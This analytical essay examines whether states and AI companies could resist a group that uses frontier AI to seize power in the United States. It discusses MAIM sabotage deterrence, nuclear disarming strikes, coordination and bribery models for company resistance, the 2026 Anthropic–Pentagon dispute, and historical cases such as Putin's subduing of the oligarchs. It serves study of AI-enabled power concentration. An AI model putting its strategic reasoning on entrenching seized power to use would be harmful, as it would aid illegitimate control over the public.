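Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a lead in superintelligence could overwhelm every rival. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead, compared with 31 tanks and 292 dead for the coalition. He credits the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as sensors, guided weapons and stealth, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

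The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up military research, because faster research means more progress over the same lag. The table gives the speed-up at which various lags would amount to a Gulf War advantage.

| Lag | Speed-up needed for a 20-year lead | Speed-up needed for a 30-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 149 | 223 |
| 4 months | 60 | 90 |
| 7 months | 34 | 51 |
| 2 years | 10 | 15 |

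Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, or a little over ten times the normal pace. At exactly ten times, a two-year lead equals 20 years of normal progress, which supports his comparison, but a four-month lead equals only about three years. He still thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader might use superhuman hacking to shut down its opponents' forces.

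The coalition also had its weapons before the war began. It spent about five months moving them to the Gulf, then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war. A group with brilliant new designs would still have to build the weapons, and its rivals could see the factories.

This victory did not disarm Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, and the official American study of the air war could not confirm that they had destroyed any. After the war, United Nations inspectors spent years uncovering Iraq's weapons programmes, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003. The war is good evidence that a side with better technology can destroy an army in the open, but much weaker evidence that it can find everything its opponent has hidden.

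The United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union even when it alone had atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949. It had about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In 1949 an American military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not make the country surrender. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

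American leaders also chose not to start a war to preserve their monopoly, so we can't tell from this episode how far a more ruthless government would have gone. But even that government would have been short of bombs and of information about targets.

The four-year atomic monopoly lasted much longer than any measured lag between the leading AI developers, so the analogy seems to suggest poor prospects for a group that is only months ahead. But bombs needed scarce uranium and plutonium, while a group could copy hacking AI onto all its chips within hours. The atomic monopoly is therefore a better guide to attacks that depend on drones, missiles or other things a group must build. Relying on it could lead us to seriously underestimate an attack that needs only software. The Gulf War is not much help in judging software attacks either, because the coalition won it with hardware.

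### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Rivals could use sabotage too. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a strategy based on sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. He wrote the proposal with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with superintelligence could overpower all the others, so no great power would wait for a rival to build it. It would spy on the rival's projects and, if one came too close, secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A government that expected this response would have less reason to try for dominance. To keep this arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states explain in advance what would provoke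 each response, let one another inspect data centres, and build them far from cities.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state instead attacks before its rival can finish the dangerous project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter AI research that runs without people, because it could cause an intelligence explosion.

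Critics doubt that states could detect a rival's bid for dominance in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are visible but better algorithms are not. DeepSeek surprised many American officials in January 2025 with a strong model trained cheaply. A state might miss a breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud computing service for a bid for dominance and attack it. Arnold adds that spying to watch a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so monitoring could cause a crisis.

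In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that bad information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think inspections and regular talks would reduce the danger. Their first point answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but MAIM would still need information that states may not have.

Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs if it turned out to be faster. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, and question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja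 think automated research could turn a lead of months into a huge one, but if it took months to years, as they estimate, a close follower would have some chance to start the same process.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND worry that states would attack too early because of poor intelligence. They also argue that the threat might not deter anyone, since a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push the other side towards less risky research and make it spend money on protection. They add that a state need not announce an exact limit, and that nobody seems eager to test how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure must be to provoke a nuclear response.

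*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a balance based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can damage it. Better defences could therefore weaken the balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if the leading projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would depend on threats to fire missiles and would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this argument, since they advise states against hardening their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout.

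None of these writers considers whether the threat would work after a small group had seized a state, but a seizure would make some parts of it easier to carry out. Foreign governments could recognise a bid for power more easily from armed robots surrounding a legislature than from chip purchases. Sabotage might also be more effective, because a regime that had replaced its soldiers and officials with AI would depend on its data centres far more than an ordinary dictatorship does. Attacking them could weaken its control at home as well as its research, though drones and robots that run AI on their own hardware would be less exposed.

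Other parts would be harder, because a group in Washington could end inspections and seal the data centres. Sabotage might also harm the domestic companies still resisting, since they could depend on the same cloud providers and power lines as the group.

The threat would also work better for some demands than for others. A foreign government could tell the group not to start fully automated research, and the group could comply without giving up power. If the government told it to restore the constitution, its members would risk prison or death by complying, and they might prefer to lose some data centres. MAIM could therefore stop the group from dominating the world while leaving it free to entrench itself at home. The group might even offer foreign inspectors access to its AI projects in exchange for a promise not to interfere.

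### Nuclear retaliation

Attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres, the last resort under MAIM, would be extremely dangerous. That danger would protect China or Russia from a group in Washington, and would protect the group from them if American missile and submarine crews obeyed its orders. Whether AI could remove this protection therefore matters to both sides.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let one holder disable the others quickly. He imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He presents these as plausible but does not show that any would work.

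Specialists have long debated more modest versions of these claims. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more doubtful that AI would let a state escape retaliation, because the state would have to defeat forces that its opponent had designed to survive.

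Even a very successful attack could be a disaster. China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. The table assumes that all of them were ready to fire and that the defences were equally likely to stop each one.

| Share destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | Chance that at least one gets through if defences stop 90% | Chance if defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 96% | 26% |
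| 99% | 6 | 47% | 6% |

China keeps many of its warheads in storage, so a surprise attack might face fewer than the table assumes. But the American system for stopping long-range missiles has succeeded in only a little over half of its tests, all of them scripted. AI might help to design a better system, but the group would have to build it, install it and rely on it without a realistic test.

Submarines are harder to destroy than missiles in silos because an attacker has to find them first. Britain and France each try to keep at least one armed submarine at sea at all times. AI can pick out faint signals in ocean recordings, but an attacker would still have to place enough sensors in the water, and other governments could notice the ships placing them. A software lead of a few months seems too short for that work. An attack on the communications that carry launch orders would need less construction,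 but Britain's submarine commanders carry sealed instructions in case their government is destroyed.

If rivals believed the group's AI could disarm them, that belief could be almost as dangerous as a real ability to do so. In a 2018 RAND report, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what opponents think it can do as on what it can do. After a seizure in Washington, officers in Moscow or Beijing might not know what the group's unreleased AI could do to their submarines or launch orders. They might put their forces on higher alert or allow local commanders to fire, which would make a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of stopping a rival by sabotage.

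Most rival holders outside the United States have no nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make the world's memory chips and chip-printing machines, rely on an American promise to defend them. A group that seized Washington could withdraw that promise or attach conditions to it, and these countries would then have to decide whether to resist the group without the nuclear protection they have had for decades.

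## Whether rivals would choose to resist

A government that had lost American protection could fight the group in Washington, refuse to deal with it, bargain with it, join it, or wait to see whether it lasted. A company with frontier AI would have similar choices. It could fight by attacking the group's networks or supplying AI to people who were attacking them. It could refuse service, which would be less dangerous because it would only have to close the group's accounts. It could bargain by continuing to sell in return for something, such as a promise to leave its managers alone. Or it could join by giving the group its models and chips for a share of power.

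Most rivals would probably be tempted to wait, since they lose little by waiting one more day and it seems to keep their other choices open. But waiting also gives the group time to consolidate, and rivals lose some of those choices once officials have occupied the data centres.

### Backing the expected winner

The soldiers Singh describes back whoever they expect to win, so they are playing a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Davidson explained on the AXRP podcast that such a game can have more than one stable outcome. Soldiers may all dislike a government and still obey it, because each expects the others to arrest anyone who rebels. They can't easily find out what the others think, because it is dangerous to be seen asking.

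A small model shows how this could work for AI companies. Suppose four companies hold frontier AI, and resistance succeeds only if at least three of them take part. A company that resists gains *B* if the resistance succeeds and loses *C* if it fails. A company that complies gets nothing either way. If *p* is the chance of success once the company has joined, it should resist when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

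If failure would hurt three times as much as success would help, the company must be more than 75% confident of success. That depends on *q*, the chance that each of the other three will resist. At least two of them must do so, and if they decide independently,

*p* = 3*q*² − 2*q*³

If one of the others has already committed publicly, the company needs only one of the remaining two, and *p* becomes 1 − (1 − *q*)².

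| Chance that each undecided company resists | Chance of success, nobody committed | Chance of success, one company committed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 65% | 84% |
| 70% | 78% | 91% |

If no company has publicly committed to resisting, the company will resist only if it thinks each of the others is more than about 67% likely to do so. One public commitment lowers that threshold to 50%. Even with identical preferences, the four companies could all resist or all comply, depending on what they initially expected of each other.

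In reality, a company that stayed quiet might also benefit from a restored constitution. If it gained *B* whenever the other three succeeded without it, it would resist only if it thought each of them was at least about 77% likely to do so. A bribe makes resistance even less likely. In the original model, if the group offers a company half of *B* to comply, the company has to be 87.5% sure of success before it refuses. If the group offers all of *B*, the company gains nothing by refusing, even if it is certain of success.

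Hadshar worries about bribes of this kind. When Qureshi suggested to her that nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, she answered that enormous returns on capital could make many of today's elites richer and so less inclined to object. Powerful organisations could also make deals in which one lets the other carry on in exchange for something it wants. The group in this example would need to bribe only two of the four companies. If it offered the best terms to whoever signed first, each company would have a reason to sign quickly.

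Companies have some advantages over soldiers in coordinating resistance. A handful of chief executives can talk to one another in an afternoon, and a company can make a commitment that is hard to take back, such as publishing its evidence of the plot. But companies are also competitors, and one that hears of another's defiance may see an opportunity to take over its customers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

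The closest case so far of a state pressuring a frontier developer is the American government's dispute with Anthropic, though it involved no seizure of power. Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. By late 2025, the two sides were arguing over military use of its model, Claude. In January 2026, the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" for all lawful purposes, according to WFMD, an American radio station.

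On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive refused to remove the company's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Officials can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also said that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which treated Claude as a danger to the country, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the limits, which treated Claude as essential to the country.

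The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for either purpose, so the dispute was largely about who would decide how it could be used. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the government's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that commanders can't be sure what a product will do if an essential supplier reserves control over its lawful military uses.

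President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

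OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Google and xAI were already supplying models for the Pentagon's AI platform. Competitors' trade bodies defended Anthropic's legal rights in a court brief (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), while competitors took over some of its work. One company's refusal will not deprive a government of AI if another sells it something nearly as good, and the developers are usually only weeks apart in capability.

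Anthropic did not cut off the military either. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with engineering support, until the Pentagon had switched to other suppliers. The United States was at war with Iran, and he did not want to deprive its forces of tools they were using. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute. American forces kept using Claude in the war while the government was calling Anthropic a security risk.

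Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions in March and struck them down on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, had denied it a hearing, and had exceeded its powers. The government's justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it covered, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The memorandum rested on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivering them, a claim the government later dropped. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

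The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against military needs in wartime, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the company's actions mattered, not its reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It reasoned that because Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. The dissenting judge answered that the law was not meant for a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly,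 according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Seventeen former national security officials, from both Republican and Democratic administrations, then asked the full court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to hear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

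The wider ban remains void for now, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and from work its contractors do for it. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The day before, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

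So a company can refuse a government's demand, accept heavy losses and survive, at least while it has private customers and judges who will hear its case. A group that had seized power would try to remove both protections. The dispute also lasted most of a year, far longer than the group might need to occupy a company's offices.

Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he objected to only two uses of Anthropic's AI. To resist after a seizure of power, a company that accepted this principle would have to decide that the people giving the orders were no longer the government. That could be hard to judge at any particular moment in a gradual takeover by a head of state. The Pentagon's formula, "any lawful use", would not help the company decide, because it covers whatever the people who control the law choose to permit.

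Anthropic's competitors could also hurt it directly. The company has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029 on computing power from Musk's SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk called Claude's alleged biases "misanthropic and evil" in February. He also co-leads Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory panel on future weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Nothing suggests that he plans to cancel, but a group that wanted to weaken Anthropic could achieve a lot by persuading this one competitor to do so.

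### Promises made together

Anthropic had acted alone in refusing the Pentagon. Later in 2026 people across the industry tried to act together, although their concern was the speed of AI development, not who would rule. Employees of AI companies wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would also admit them.

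In the model, cooperation could start this way, with one company committing itself before it knows what the others will do. But admitting evaluators is much less risky for a company than defying a government that can arrest its chief executive. Only an agreement on pace would have required the companies to give up some of their lead, and it remained a proposal.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It shows that the leading developers can agree on a text quickly when a president brings them together. It would be a weak check on a president, because Trump said he would choose the person who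 oversees it. A group that controlled the White House would inherit that power.

The letter may be the more useful precedent for resistance. If employees of competing companies can organise around one concern, they could also warn each other about a plot or jointly refuse to help with it. Their refusal would matter less as AI took over their work.

The same contacts could help companies collude. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel lasts only if its members can tell when one of them is cheating. That is easier when there are few of them and each can see what the others do. An agreement to slow down needs the same conditions, and inspectors inside each company would help provide them. Companies that could verify a pause could also verify that nobody was selling advanced AI to a regional government or an opposition party. A head of state might offer to protect their joint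 monopoly from newcomers in exchange for exclusive access to their best models.

Competition law makes agreements between AI companies risky, whether they are meant to resist a seizure of power or to share in it. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. A joint refusal to serve an unlawful government would have a stronger claim to be political speech, but the companies' lawyers would probably advise against agreeing to one in advance, and a captured justice department could prosecute the companies for it afterwards. It would help if the companies published any such agreement, because publicity would do little harm to a promise not to serve a government that cancels elections but would make a plan to share power with a president hard to defend.

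### Picking off owners one at a time

Governments have subdued powerful private owners before, and two recent cases are well studied. In both, the government was already in office, so the cases are more like a head of state consolidating power than a company seizing it.

When Vladimir Putin became president of Russia in 2000, a few businessmen owned much of the country's oil, metals and national television. Vladimir Gusinsky owned NTV, the channel most critical of Putin. Police arrested him in June 2000, and he agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, in a deal under which prosecutors would drop the charges. Gazprom took control of NTV the following April. In 2004, three years after the takeover, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had used Gusinsky's detention to force the sale. Boris Berezovsky, another critic, sold his share in the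 main national channel to Roman Abramovich, a fellow oil magnate.

In July 2000 Putin met 21 leading businessmen. By most accounts they reached an unwritten understanding that the businessmen could keep what they had acquired in the 1990s if they stayed out of politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, kept funding opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, and by the end of 2004 the state oil company Rosneft owned the main part of Yukos. Abramovich's oil company, Sibneft, had just merged with Yukos, but it backed out of the merger within weeks of the arrest.

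In *Putin and the 'Oligarchs'* (2005), the political scientist William Tompson explained the breakdown as a commitment problem. The state could not convince the owners that it would respect their property, and the owners could not convince the state that they would stay out of politics. AI companies would have even more reason to doubt a promise from the group, because it would have little reason to keep its word once it had copied a company's weights and no longer needed the company's staff.

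Putin concentrated on the three main television channels, from which most Russians got their news, and left smaller outlets alone for years. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach has pointed out that Putin did not need to control every newspaper. A group that had seized power might similarly take over the three or four developers with the best models and ignore most users of open-weight models.

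China's government began acting against its technology companies in 2020. That October, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Regulators stopped the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, on 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Didi, a taxi-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021 against the wishes of officials, who opened an investigation and removed its app from Chinese app stores within days. The other companies did not protest. Tencent and Alibaba each promised 100 billion yuan for social causes, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

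The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang writes in *High Wire* (2024) that under this kind of regulation, officials anxious to please the leadership do too little at first and then far too much. The campaign did enough economic damage that Beijing eased it in 2022. The state needed the companies to keep producing, which limited how harshly it could punish them. A group whose AI could run a captured company would be less constrained.

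Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that the Communist Party firmly controls Chinese technology companies, whereas the balance of power between American companies and their government is unsettled. If a group seized power in Washington, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would therefore probably count as one rival holder, with Beijing making the decisions.

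The Russian owners and the Chinese companies had the money to resist together, but each government went after a few of them while the rest hoped to be spared. This is what we would expect if every owner thought the state would win. The analogy has an important limit, because an oil company cannot use its wells to hack a ministry or publish a leader's secrets. Frontier AI might give its owners ways to fight back that Khodorkovsky never had, but they would need to use them before the police arrived.

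### How states respond to coups abroad

Foreign governments do not share the companies' fear of arrest, but their record of opposing coups is mixed. A 2015 study by Megan Shannon, Clayton Thyne and two colleagues found that foreign governments and international organisations were more likely to react to coups that overthrew democracies, happened after the Cold War, or took place in countries with close ties to the rest of the world. A seizure of power in Washington would meet all three conditions and get a strong reaction, but it is less clear whether that reaction would go beyond statements.

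Outside pressure seems to have affected what coup leaders did after taking power. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, but that most later ones led to competitive elections within five years. They attribute the change to Western governments making aid conditional on elections, and found that countries more dependent on aid were more likely to hold them. Thyne and colleagues reported in *Even Generals Need Friends* (2018) that foreign reactions also influenced how long the new rulers lasted. These findings are averages, mostly from poor countries, whereas a regime holding 72% of the world's compute would not depend on anyone's aid.

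Force has reversed a few coups. Haiti's army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991, and three years of sanctions failed to bring him back. He returned in October 1994, after the generals agreed to leave while US invasion aircraft were on their way. In Sierra Leone, a Nigerian-led force drove out a junta in 1998, nine months after its coup. In both cases a much stronger country acted against a weak one nearby.

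When stronger outside powers hesitated, coup leaders usually stayed in power. After soldiers seized power in Niger in July 2023, the West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to use force if they didn't restore the president within a week. It never did, and it lifted most of its sanctions the following February. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, all under military rule, then left the bloc. The United States never formally decided whether the Egyptian army's removal of President Mohamed Morsi in 2013 was a coup, because calling it one would have legally required cutting off aid to an ally. Governments that wanted to keep trading with a group that had seized power in Washington could find similar ways to avoid calling it a coup, especially if a head of state had taken power gradually.

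The best comparison for a seizure in a great power may be Russia after the Bolsheviks took Petrograd in November 1917. Britain, France, Japan, the United States and others sent troops and supplies to the Bolsheviks' opponents during the civil war. The intervening countries disagreed about their aims, their populations were tired of war, and the Russian forces they supported were divided. Most of the foreign troops had left by 1920, and the Bolsheviks won. The United States recognised their government in 1933. The intervening countries had acted while the Bolsheviks were still consolidating power, when resistance had its best chance, but none wanted to defeat them enough to make the effort it would have taken.

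Many governments would also be weaker now. Segal doubts that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union can become independent of American and Chinese AI. A government whose hospitals and ministries ran on American models would have to consider that it might lose access to them if it condemned the group. Segal notes that companies, too, could cut off weaker states' access to data, compute or models in a dispute.

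### How a contest could end

If some rivals did resist, the most likely result may be a bargain. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 why two sides should usually be able to find one. Suppose a group in Washington and a foreign rival dispute something worth 1. The group would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The group can then expect 0.5 from a war and the rival 0.3, so both do better under any settlement that gives the group between 0.5 and 0.7.

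Fearon argues that wars happen anyway because each side may hide its strength or be unable to make a believable promise to keep the bargain. Both problems would be severe here. The group's best models would be secret, and its power might be growing fast. Suppose its chance of winning will rise to 0.9 in a year. It would then expect 0.8 from a war after losses, so the rival could hope to keep at most 0.2 in a new settlement. If the rival can get 0.3 by fighting now, it may attack even though a fair settlement is available today. Inspections of the group's AI research might reassure the rival.

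The group and its rivals could make a bargain that protected everyone except the people the group had overthrown. China might agree not to interfere in Washington if the United States did not interfere in Asia. The American companies might keep their businesses if they stayed out of politics, as the Russian owners were supposed to.

The contest could also divide territory. When the Chinese Communists won the mainland in 1949, the Nationalist government escaped to Taiwan with much of its army and gold, and American naval protection from 1950 helped it survive. A rival AI company could try something similar by moving its staff and weights to an allied country with data centres. It would have to leave most of its compute behind, so its hosts would need to supply chips as well as protection. Inside the United States, a division would require regional governments that commanded loyal forces and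 controlled large data centres, which few do. In either case the group could entrench itself in the territory it held, but it would face a rival that had AI and wanted to remove it from power.

War could also start if the group expected others to attack its data centres and struck first, or it could grow out of a smaller attack. A rival might disable a data centre to slow the group's research, and the group might retaliate because it could not tell whether a larger attack was beginning.
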